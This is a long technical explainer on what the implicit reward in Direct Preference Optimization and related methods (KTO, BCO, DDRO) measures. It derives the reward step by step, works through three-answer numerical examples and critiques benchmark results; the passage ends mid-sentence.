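# What the implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization and related methods measures

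## What the implicit reward is and where it comes from

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person, or another model standing in for a person, has picked the better answer. Earlier methods used such pairs to train a separate model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO drops the scoring model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a score for any answer can be computed from two probabilities: the probability that the trained model gives the answer, and the probability that a fixed earlier model gives it. This score, called the implicit reward, is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, multiplied by a constant.

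DPO spread quickly. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it. The implicit reward is also used for reward modeling. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a work on testing reward models, counts DPO-trained models as one family of them. Whether the implicit reward is suitable for this use depends on how it arises.

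### Answers, probabilities and pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the three tokens of an answer have step probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09, their product. Over hundreds of tokens such products become extremely small, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over answers, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning and usually written π.

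A language model that has only been pretrained continues a prompt rather than answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, and then with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. This raises the log-probability of those answers and produces a model that follows instructions and stops when it has answered. However, this stage does not compare one decent answer with another.

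In the setup of Rafailov and colleagues, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and a labeller picks the better one. Each record holds the prompt x and a preference pair, which consists of the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. One dataset in their experiments, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, has 170,000 conversations that each end in such a pair.

Turning choices into scores takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952; the Elo ratings of chess players are the same model on a different scale. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that one answer beats another is

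P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / ( exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) ) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of log 2 (logarithms here are natural ones) gives odds of two to one, and a gap of log 4 gives four to one. Only the gap counts: add 5 to every reward and no probability changes.

### A reward with a price on drifting

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts by fitting an explicit reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), which makes the observed choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

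Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers earn high rewards, but at a price. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A reward model is only reliable on answers like the ones it learned from. So the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. The algebra runs prompt by prompt, so write π(y) for π(y | x) for the moment:

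J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and its first part is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ref(y) )

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model even when moving away would increase reward.

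The log-ratio first appears here as a penalty, but DPO uses the same quantity as a reward. The derivation shows how that can be legitimate.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Write the penalty out, so that both parts of J are averages over the policy's answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · ( r(y) − β log( π(y) / ref(y) ) )

Take out a factor of −β, and write r(y)/β as log exp(r(y)/β), which lets the two logarithms merge:

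J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This is almost −β times a KL divergence. The trouble is that ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) doesn't sum to one over all answers, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing by its sum repairs that:

Z(x) = Σ ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

opt(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the partition function. It depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but the policy doesn't appear in it. The objective becomes

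J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ opt)

Training can't change the first term. The second is never above zero, and reaches zero only when π equals opt. So the optimal policy is opt, which is the reference model's probabilities reweighted by the exponential of the reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the identity in this form, under the conditions that the policy and reference give positive probability to the same answers and that Z(x) and the averages are finite.

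The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory, where Kappen and Todorov reached related results in the 2000s. The most helpful reading comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which treats the reference model as a prior, the reward as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

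What Rafailov and colleagues did was run the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( opt(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The original formula turned a reward into a policy, whereas this one turns a policy into the reward for which that policy is optimal, apart from a term that cannot be computed in practice. That term contains Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token answers alone. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, call the enumeration impractical.

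But Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log( opt(y⁺ | x) / ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( opt(y⁻ | x) / ref(y⁻ | x) )

The last step puts the policy in training, π, where the unknown optimal policy stood, and chooses its parameters to make the labels as likely as possible. That gives the DPO loss, averaged over all the pairs:

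loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

This is the loss of the explicit reward model, with β times the log-ratio replacing r. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes this scaled log-ratio from the two log-probabilities and returns it as "rewards". Their default β is 0.1, so a log-ratio gap of 10 between two answers gives a reward gap of 1 and a predicted 73% preference for the answer with the higher reward.

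The four log-probabilities in the loss can also be grouped into two margins. The policy margin is log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x), and the reference margin is the same difference under the reference model. The loss depends on the policy margin minus the reference margin, multiplied by β. Before the first training step the policy is the reference model, so the two margins are equal and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, no matter which answer the model favours. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states the consequence as a proposition: DPO raises the log-odds of the chosen answer relative to the reference model's log-odds.

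DPO produced good policies. With GPT-4 judging summaries of Reddit posts, the DPO model's summary beat the human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF at its best sampling setting. These win rates measure the quality of the policy's own writing. They are weaker evidence of how well the implicit reward scores text from other sources, because a model can write good summaries and still rank other people's badly.

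### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are log 1, log 2 and log 4, so people prefer C to A four times in five, and prefer C to B and B to A two times in three. With β set to 1, the values of exp(reward/β) are 1, 2 and 4.

Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The sum, Z, is 1.6. Dividing by it gives the optimal policy.

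| Answer | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.47 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The implicit reward ranks C first, B second and A last, as people do. The policy's own probabilities follow a different order, with C the least likely answer and A tied for the most likely.

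This is the exact optimum, so it does not reflect a failure in training. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 1.39, but its KL penalty would be log 10, or 2.30, for a net of −0.92. The unchanged reference model gets an average reward of 0.35 with no penalty. The optimal policy gets an average reward of 0.61 and has a penalty of 0.14, for a net of 0.47, which is log 1.6, as the identity above requires.

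The Bayesian reading makes this less strange. A medical test can multiply the odds of a rare disease by ten and still leave the disease unlikely. The size of the update measures the strength of the evidence, while the final probability also depends on how common the disease was beforehand. Likewise, the ratio 2.5 is an update, and 0.25 is a final probability.

Setting β = 1 heavily penalizes divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1 the exponentials become 1, 1,024 and 1,048,576, and the optimal policy answers C 99.7% of the time. With real answers, the effect can persist even at β = 0.1, because a reward gap of log 4 shifts the margin by about 14 units of log-probability, and two long answers can differ by more than that under the reference model.

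### What the derivation assumes

For the implicit reward to match people's reward, several things have to hold at once.

DPO's derivation relies on people's choices following the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score. Such scores can't represent cyclic preferences, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If preferences are cyclic, the loss still has a minimum, but there is no true reward for the log-ratio to equal.

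The policy must also be able to represent any distribution over answers. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum for a "general non-parametric policy class", and Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, call this a key assumption with real consequences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that actual language models cannot represent every distribution, because they have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer.

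The coverage assumption has two parts. The reference model must give every answer a positive probability, because the ratio divides by it, and the comparisons must cover all the answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that multiplying the probabilities of both answers in a pair by the same factor leaves the DPO loss for that pair unchanged. Suppose that, in the three-answer example, labellers compared A with B but never C. A perfect fit then requires only that the policy give A and B equal probability, because 0.6 × 1 equals 0.3 × 2. The policies (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) all fit. Their ratios for C are 2.5, 1 and 9, even though the data and loss are identical, because no label constrains C.

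Finally, the fit must be perfect, which means that training reaches the minimum of the loss and has enough labels to determine how often people choose each answer. The 80% preference for C over A is a rate across many judgements, and a dataset with one label per pair records only one of them.

### What pairs leave undetermined

Even if all of that holds, the implicit reward still differs from people's reward. In the table, A has a reward of 0 and an implicit reward of −0.47, B has 0.69 and 0.22, and C has 1.39 and 0.92. Each implicit reward is lower than the reward by β log Z, which is 0.47 here.

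Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so more preference data wouldn't help distinguish them. In each family of such functions, exactly one can be written as β times a log-ratio, the one whose partition function equals 1. The zero point of the implicit reward therefore comes from the requirement that probabilities sum to one. An implicit reward of zero means that the policy gives the answer the same probability as the reference model does, not that the answer is mediocre. Similarly, a negative value doesn't mean that the answer is bad.

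If one answer's probability goes up, another's must come down. The average implicit reward over answers drawn from the reference model is −β · KL(ref ‖ π), which is never positive. In the example it is −0.12. Falling implicit rewards during training don't by themselves show that the answers are getting worse. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, link such a decline to the choice of reference model.

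Comparisons across prompts fail for the same reason. Take a second prompt with the same reference probabilities, where the three answers have rewards log 10, log 20 and log 40. Each reward is log 10 higher than its counterpart on the first prompt, but the optimal policy and the ratios are the same. C gets an implicit reward of 0.92 on both prompts, although its true rewards are 1.39 and 3.69. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the reward as β times the log-ratio plus an offset for each prompt, and *Reward Auditor* drops the partition function only for comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The derivation does not justify sorting a whole dataset by implicit reward to find its best answers overall.

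The loss for an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs also depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so the pairs don't determine its offset for each prompt either. That offset comes from how the network happens to generalise. Earlier RLHF work commonly shifted the rewards to average zero, which is also a convention.

What survives is the gap between two answers to one prompt, and even that needs careful reading. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimum as a sum:

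policy margin = reference margin + reward gap / β

For C against A, the reference margin is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. The reward gap adds 1.39, so the policy margin is −0.41 after rounding. The policy still gives A a higher probability than C, but by a much smaller margin than the reference model does. Yang and colleagues conclude that in such cases DPO optimises an advantage relative to the reference model instead of agreement with people's preferences, and that DPO and RLHF then have different objectives. The first claim is the one that matters to anyone who wants to use the ratio as a score. The second looks too strong, because with every pair compared and enough labels, the DPO loss in this example has its minimum at (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), which is also the optimum of the RLHF objective.

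The example started with known rewards, so we can easily confirm that the 2.5 for C reflects a preference. With a real model we have only two probabilities, and training can make an answer more likely for reasons unrelated to people's preferences. A high ratio may therefore mean that people prefer the answer, or only that it is more likely than before.

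## Write down which two distributions the ratio compares

The log-ratio compares the policy with the reference model. It reflects preferences only if training has made it match some ratio in the data, and which ratio depends on the method. DPO fits the odds that one answer beats another. Other methods fit the ratio of an answer's frequency among the chosen answers to its frequency among the rejected answers or in the reference model's own output. In simple cases these ratios rank answers the same way, but they differ in size and lead to different policies.

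### Estimating a ratio with a classifier

Suppose we have samples from two distributions, p and q, and want to estimate the density ratio p(y)/q(y), which measures how much more likely an item y is under p than under q. If we estimate the two distributions separately and divide, a small error in a small denominator becomes a large error in the ratio. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) adds that the ratio can be computed from the two densities but doesn't determine them, so estimating the ratio alone is the easier problem.

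The standard method is to train a classifier. Mix equal numbers of samples from p and q, and train the classifier to output the probability s(y) that item y came from p. Bayes' rule gives the true value of that probability:

c(y) = p(y) / ( p(y) + q(y) )

At item y, the classifier's average loss is −c log s − (1 − c) log(1 − s). The derivative with respect to s is (s − c) / (s(1 − s)), which is negative below s = c and positive above it, so the minimum lies at s = c. The odds of the best classifier are therefore

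s(y) / (1 − s(y)) = c(y) / (1 − c(y)) = p(y) / q(y)

and its log-odds equal the log density ratio. If p supplies more samples than q, the log-odds also contain the logarithm of the ratio of the sample sizes, which is the same for every item.

*Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) builds on versions of this method that go back to Qin in 1998, and *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023) gives the same derivation for particle physics. The method requires q to be positive wherever p is, a condition that *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) includes in its set-up. Real classifiers are never quite optimal, but *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that the ratio from a nearly optimal classifier is the exact ratio of two distributions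 close to p and q. This closeness is an average over all items, so the ratio for a rare item can still be badly wrong, and nearly every long answer from a language model is rare.

### DPO compares a pair with its reverse

The DPO loss, −log σ(z), is also a classifier's loss, where z is β times the log-ratio gap between the two answers. The items being classified are ordered pairs of answers. One distribution produces pairs with the chosen answer first, and the other produces the same pairs with the answers swapped.

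In the earlier three-answer example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the preference odds are 1 : 2 : 4. If the reference model writes both answers of each pair, about 120 of 1,000 pairs contain an A and a C, and labellers choose C in 96 of these and A in 24. The density ratio for the ordered pair (C, A) is 96/24, or 4, which equals the Bradley–Terry odds. How often the reference model writes A or C affects both counts equally, so it cancels.

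Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, put this into a formula for the optimal policy, their Proposition 1:

opt(y⁺) / opt(y⁻) = ref(y⁺) / ref(y⁻) × ( P(y⁺ beats y⁻) / P(y⁻ beats y⁺) )^(1/β)

This is the earlier policy margin equation with the logarithms removed and the reward gap written as preference odds. For C against A with β = 1, it gives (0.1/0.6) × 4, or 0.67.

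Kim and colleagues point out that such ratios, taken over all pairs of answers, determine a distribution if every answer and every comparison outcome has positive probability. The formula contains no reward but still depends on Bradley–Terry. The policy ratio for C over A equals the ratio for C over B times the ratio for B over A, so the preference odds must multiply in the same way, as they do here (4 = 2 × 2). If the labels violate this, no policy satisfies the formula for all three pairs. The logistic loss is optional, because it belongs to a family of losses, named after Bregman, that share this optimum.

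A log-ratio gap of 10 can't be interpreted as a preference without knowing β, because the policy contains the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, that is the tenth power. If C beats A in 75% of a small sample of labels instead of 80%, the odds fall from 4 to 3, and the policy's ratio of C to A falls by a factor of 18. The implicit reward gap, which includes the factor β, only falls from 1.39 to 1.10.

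Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat safety the same way in *BSO*. Each answer in their data has a label s, which is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and they subtract a constant penalty K from the reward of unsafe answers. The formula for the optimal policy then gains a third factor, exp(−K(s⁺ − s⁻)/β). Suppose that C is unsafe in the example, with K = log 4 and β = 1. The optimal policy becomes (0.46, 0.46, 0.08), and A and C get the same implicit reward although people find C more helpful four times in five. The developer chose K, so part of the ratio now reflects that choice rather than anyone's comparison. A large K made training unstable, so they also swap the chosen and rejected labels if the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and drop the pair if both are unsafe. On the PKU-SafeRLHF data, their method improved both helpfulness and harmlessness for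 two small models, as judged by other models.

### Two piles: chosen answers and rejected answers

Now ignore which answers met in a pair. Put all the chosen answers for a prompt in one pile and all the rejected ones in another. Let p⁺(y) be the share of y in the first pile and p⁻(y) its share in the second. If the reference model wrote both answers of every pair, then

p⁺(y) = 2 · ref(y) · w(y)

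p⁻(y) = 2 · ref(y) · (1 − w(y))

Here w(y) is the probability that y beats an answer sampled from the reference model, where a comparison between identical answers counts as one half. For C, this is 0.6 × 4/5 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.73.

| Answer | Reference | w | p⁺ | p⁻ | p⁺/p⁻ | p⁺/reference | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.504 | 0.696 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1 |
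| B | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.146 | 0.054 | 2.70 | 1.46 | 4 |

Dividing the two formulas gives p⁺/p⁻ = w/(1 − w). This density ratio is the odds that an answer beats a typical answer from the pool, whereas Bradley–Terry gives the odds that it beats one particular answer.

The three ratios put answers in the same order. Under Bradley–Terry, a better answer does better against every opponent, so it also does better on average. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, prove a more general lemma, also only about order, for rankings of several answers. They assume that each answer has a fixed utility that decides every comparison, and that higher ranks count more towards p⁺ relative to p⁻. Under these assumptions, an answer with higher utility never has a lower p⁺/p⁻.

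The scale does differ. Dividing the p⁺/p⁻ column by its value for A gives 1 : 1.93 : 3.73. The difference arises because p⁺/p⁻ ignores which answers were paired. If we match a random chosen answer with a random rejected one, we get C over A with probability 0.146 × 0.696 and A over C with probability 0.504 × 0.054, so the odds are 3.73. DPO trained on such reshuffled pairs would learn 3.73 instead of 4.

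The difference is small here, but it can be large. If a pool has two equally common answers and one beats the other 100 times for every loss, half of each answer's comparisons are still against copies of itself. As a result, p⁺/p⁻ is 2.92 for the better answer and 0.34 for the worse one. The first value is 8.5 times the second, while the true odds are 100 to 1.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), two relatives of DPO, learn from answers that someone has marked good or bad one at a time. Haldar and colleagues interpret both as estimating how far p⁺ is from p⁻. BCO is the classifier method described above with the implicit reward as its log-odds, so with a perfect fit the reward equals log(p⁺/p⁻) plus a constant. KTO corresponds to a cruder measure, the total variation distance. Its loss at an answer is proportional to (p⁻ − p⁺) · σ(implicit reward).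 If p⁺ is larger, raising the reward always lowers the loss, whether p⁺/p⁻ is 1.4 or 140. Apart from the constraint that probabilities sum to one, the reward only has to be positive where p⁺ is larger and negative where p⁻ is larger.

### Making the chosen answers the goal

In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO), Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) take p⁺ itself as the target policy. They object that DPO and KTO each assume a model of human choice, and that if the model is wrong, more data won't lead to what people prefer.

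Their data are single answers with a mark for preferred or not preferred. They assume that the reference model wrote the answers and that the same share t gets the "preferred" mark on every prompt. The reference model is then a fixed mixture of the two piles:

ref(y) = t · p⁺(y) + (1 − t) · p⁻(y)

Divide by p⁺(y) and solve for the density ratio:

p⁻(y) / p⁺(y) = ( ref(y) / p⁺(y) − t ) / (1 − t)

A classifier can estimate the left side from the two piles. The right side contains p⁺ and two things we already know. DDRO puts the policy π where p⁺ stands and calls the result g:

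g(y) = ( ref(y) / π(y) − t ) / (1 − t)

The loss is the average of log(1 + g) over preferred answers plus the average of log(1 + 1/g) over the others. This is the classifier loss again. At its minimum, g equals p⁻/p⁺ and π equals p⁺. In the example, t is one half because every pair contains one preferred answer and one other. For C, ref/p⁺ is 0.685 and g is 0.37, which matches p⁻/p⁺ = 0.054/0.146.

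The mixture limits how large the ratio can be. Since (1 − t) · p⁻ can't be negative, p⁺ can't exceed ref/t. With t at one half, no answer can more than double its probability, so the log-ratio can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. In the same example, DPO with β = 0.1 gives C a log-ratio of 2.3, which is ordinary for DPO but impossible for a perfect fit of the mixture-based method.

The assumption that t is constant across prompts holds automatically for pairs from the reference model. It is doubtful when answers are marked good or bad individually, because an easy prompt will get mostly good answers and a hard one mostly bad answers. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) call the constant an approximation in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*.

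Higuchi and Suzuki's main theoretical claim is statistical consistency. They bound the average squared distance between the learned policy and p⁺, without assuming any model of human choice. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of answers in the smaller set, down to a remainder that vanishes if the model can represent p⁺. However, the bound also divides by the square of the smallest probability that p⁺ gives to any answer it can produce. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which puts a factor above 10⁶⁰ into the bound. The theorem therefore describes the result of unlimited data but is almost uninformative for a dataset of 60,000 prompts.

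The experiments also didn't use the loss in the theorem. That loss produced sudden spikes in the gradient, so Higuchi and Suzuki passed each term through log σ before averaging. Takahashi and colleagues point out that the consistency guarantee doesn't cover this version. In the three-answer example with t at one half, the change also moves the minimum of the loss from (0.504, 0.35, 0.146) to about (0.34, 0.46, 0.20).

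The benchmark results are mixed. Higuchi and Suzuki trained three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, and compared DDRO with KTO and BCO on single marks. DDRO beat KTO on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, with all four models. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares whole answers, KTO was well ahead:

| Model | KTO | DDRO (single marks) | DPO | DDRO (pairs split up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 73.6% | 58.4% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
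| Pythia 2.8B | 72.1% | 57.4% | 58.9% | 67.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73.4% | 59.9% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | 66.4% | 52.8% | 55.6% | 59.7% |

The paper says that KTO "slightly outperforms" DDRO on AlpacaEval, but "slightly" understates a gap of 14 to 15 points. AlpacaEval is the only one of the five benchmarks that measures which answer a judge prefers, so it bears most directly on a claim about preferences. Part of the gap may be due to KTO's learning rate, which was ten times DDRO's.

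The comparison with DPO used a different, paired dataset. DDRO received the same answers without the information about which had been compared with each other, and still led on AlpacaEval by 4 to 8 points. DPO was ahead on school mathematics and general knowledge for three of the four models, though by about one point at most. Kim and colleagues had objected that unpaired data can't capture preferences between specific answers. That is correct, as the drop from 4 to 3.73 shows, but losing this information didn't visibly hurt the policies here.

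### Imitating the chosen answers

*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) arrives at p⁺ from imitation learning, where a model learns by copying an expert. The expert here is whatever process produced the chosen answers.

They argue that RLHF already does this. Take a policy of the form ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z, and pick the reward r that makes the chosen answers as likely as possible. Up to a constant, the loss for one chosen answer is

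−r(y⁺) + log Σ ref(y) · exp(r(y))

The sum is again the partition function, which nobody can compute in practice. Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model in the sum with a distribution that gives probability one half to each answer in the pair. The loss then becomes, up to a constant, −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for a reward model.

The algebra is right, but the replacement changes the result. In the example, exact imitation makes exp(r) proportional to p⁺/ref, which is 0.84 : 1.17 : 1.46, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss makes it proportional to 1 : 2 : 4. With β = 1, the RLHF policy is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), while the distribution of chosen answers is (0.504, 0.35, 0.146). So RLHF on ordinary preference pairs imitates the chosen answers only in a loose sense.

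The claim does hold when the first answer in each pair comes from p⁺ and the second is a fresh answer from the reference model that nobody has judged. The DPO loss with β = 1 then has its minimum at p⁺, and Xiao and colleagues derive DPO as a special case of their framework under this condition. In ordinary preference data, the second answer has lost a comparison, so it comes from p⁻.

The same substitution appears in the method they propose. One version of its loss is

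loss = −π(y⁺)/ref(y⁺) + ½ ( π(y⁻)/ref(y⁻) )²

The derivation compares chosen answers with the reference model. If the answers in the squared term came from that model, the minimum would be at p⁺. Xiao and colleagues use the rejected answers there instead, so the loss compares chosen answers with rejected ones. They do this because they want training to make rejected answers less likely and because it worked well in their experiments. In the example, the change moves the minimum to (0.374, 0.378, 0.249), which is almost exactly DPO's target at β = 1.

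In the paper's tests with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 60% of the time for summaries and 65% for dialogues. DPO scored 58% and 59%. These results are good, but a perfect copy of the process behind the chosen answers would win only half the time. Either the policy's answers are better than those from p⁺, or GPT-4's preferences differ from those of the people who chose the answers.

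The targets for the example, all from the same labels and the same reference model, are these:

| Target | Policy for A, B, C | Ratio to reference for A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, unchanged | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.35 |
| p⁺ (DDRO, exact imitation) | 0.504, 0.35, 0.146 | 0.84, 1.17, 1.46 | 0.45 |
| Imitation loss with rejected answers | 0.374, 0.378, 0.249 | 0.62, 1.26, 2.49 | 0.61 |
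| DPO, β = 1 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.63, 1.25, 2.5 | 0.61 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.000006, 0.003, 0.997 | 0.00001, 0.01, 9.97 | 1.38 |

"The aligned policy" could refer to the policy from any of these methods. The most common answer is A under p⁺ but C under DPO with β = 0.1. p⁺ is a modest goal, because it is also the ideal result of plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Xiao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning still does worse in practice because the two goals coincide only with full data and unlimited computing. With less, fine-tuning spreads probability over everything in the data, while their objective concentrates it on the best answers.

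### Whether p⁺ is the true preference

Higuchi and Suzuki describe p⁺ as the true preferred distribution and say that DDRO converges to it whatever people's preferences are. We can test this by holding the preferences fixed and changing everything else.

Changing the writer can change p⁺ even when nobody's taste changes. If the odds stay at 1 : 2 : 4 but the pool contains A, B and C in equal shares, p⁺ changes from (0.504, 0.35, 0.146) to (0.230, 0.333, 0.437), so C replaces A as the most common preferred answer. The pool doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry odds because it cancels out of them.

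The selection rule also affects p⁺. Haldar and colleagues give the distribution of the answer at each rank when a labeller ranks k answers from a pool and makes no errors. For the original pool, the best of two answers has the distribution (0.36, 0.45, 0.19), and the best of four has (0.13, 0.53, 0.34). Going from two candidates per prompt to four therefore raises the share of C in p⁺ from 19% to 34%.

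Avoiding Bradley–Terry should help most when preferences are cyclic. Higuchi and Suzuki use the cycle from the previous section, with the same winning chance in each pair, to prove that Bradley–Terry can fail. But p⁺ can't express the cycle either. If the three answers are equally common in the pool and equally likely under the reference model, each wins half its comparisons, so p⁺ equals the reference model. DDRO and DPO then both leave the policy unchanged. With the original pool of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and winning chances of 80%, p⁺/ref is 1.12 for A, 0.70 for B and 1.18 for C. C has the highest ratio, even though it loses to B 80% of the time, because it usually beats A and the pool is mostly A.

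So consistency does hold, but it means converging to a distribution defined by how the data were collected. DPO has the opposite strength and weakness. Under a perfect fit, its odds don't depend on the pool, but only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Independence from the pool seems more useful than consistency for a score that has to carry over to answers from other writers.

p⁺ also depends on the labeller. Takahashi and colleagues say that by "true human preference" they mean the distribution defined by an annotator, not a preference that all humans share. In the comparison of DDRO with DPO, the annotator was GPT-4. The data came from UltraFeedback, which has four completions for each of 64,000 prompts, all scored by GPT-4. The completion with the highest score became the chosen answer, and a random one of the other three became the rejected answer. The "true" preferred distribution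 in that experiment is therefore the distribution of completions that GPT-4 scored highest out of four.

The models in training hadn't written those completions, so the reference model was not the mixture of the chosen and rejected distributions that DDRO's algebra requires. When the completions come from several other models, p⁺/p⁻ can also reflect which model wrote a completion, since some models will supply a larger share of the chosen completions than of the rejected ones.

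## Check whether the labels carry preference or only the source of the answers

Some preference datasets take every chosen answer from one source, P, and every rejected answer from another, Q, so the label only records the source. Developers do this on purpose to avoid judging each pair. They pick a stronger model as P and a weaker one as Q, and assume that the stronger model's answers are better. The implicit reward trained on these pairs measures everything that distinguishes P's text from Q's, including differences unrelated to quality.

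### The reward that two sources imply

Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities with which the two sources write answer y to a given prompt, and suppose that they write independently of each other. Take two answers, a and b. The pair with a chosen and b rejected turns up with frequency P(a)·Q(b), and the reverse with frequency P(b)·Q(a). Among all pairs made of these two answers, the share in which a is the chosen one is

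P(a)Q(b) / ( P(a)Q(b) + P(b)Q(a) ) = σ( log( P(a)/Q(a) ) − log( P(b)/Q(b) ) )

Dividing the numerator and denominator by Q(a)·Q(b) gives the right side, which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log(P/Q). The data fit this model exactly, even though nobody judged the answers.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this and its converse in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The converse is that for any preferences that follow Bradley–Terry, some pair of independent sources produces the same odds. The odds of 1 : 2 : 4 in the three-answer example, for instance, also result if Q writes A, B and C equally often and P writes them with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The labels then look just as they would if people had compared the answers. A good Bradley–Terry fit therefore can't show whether a person made the choices or a script filled them in from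 the model names.

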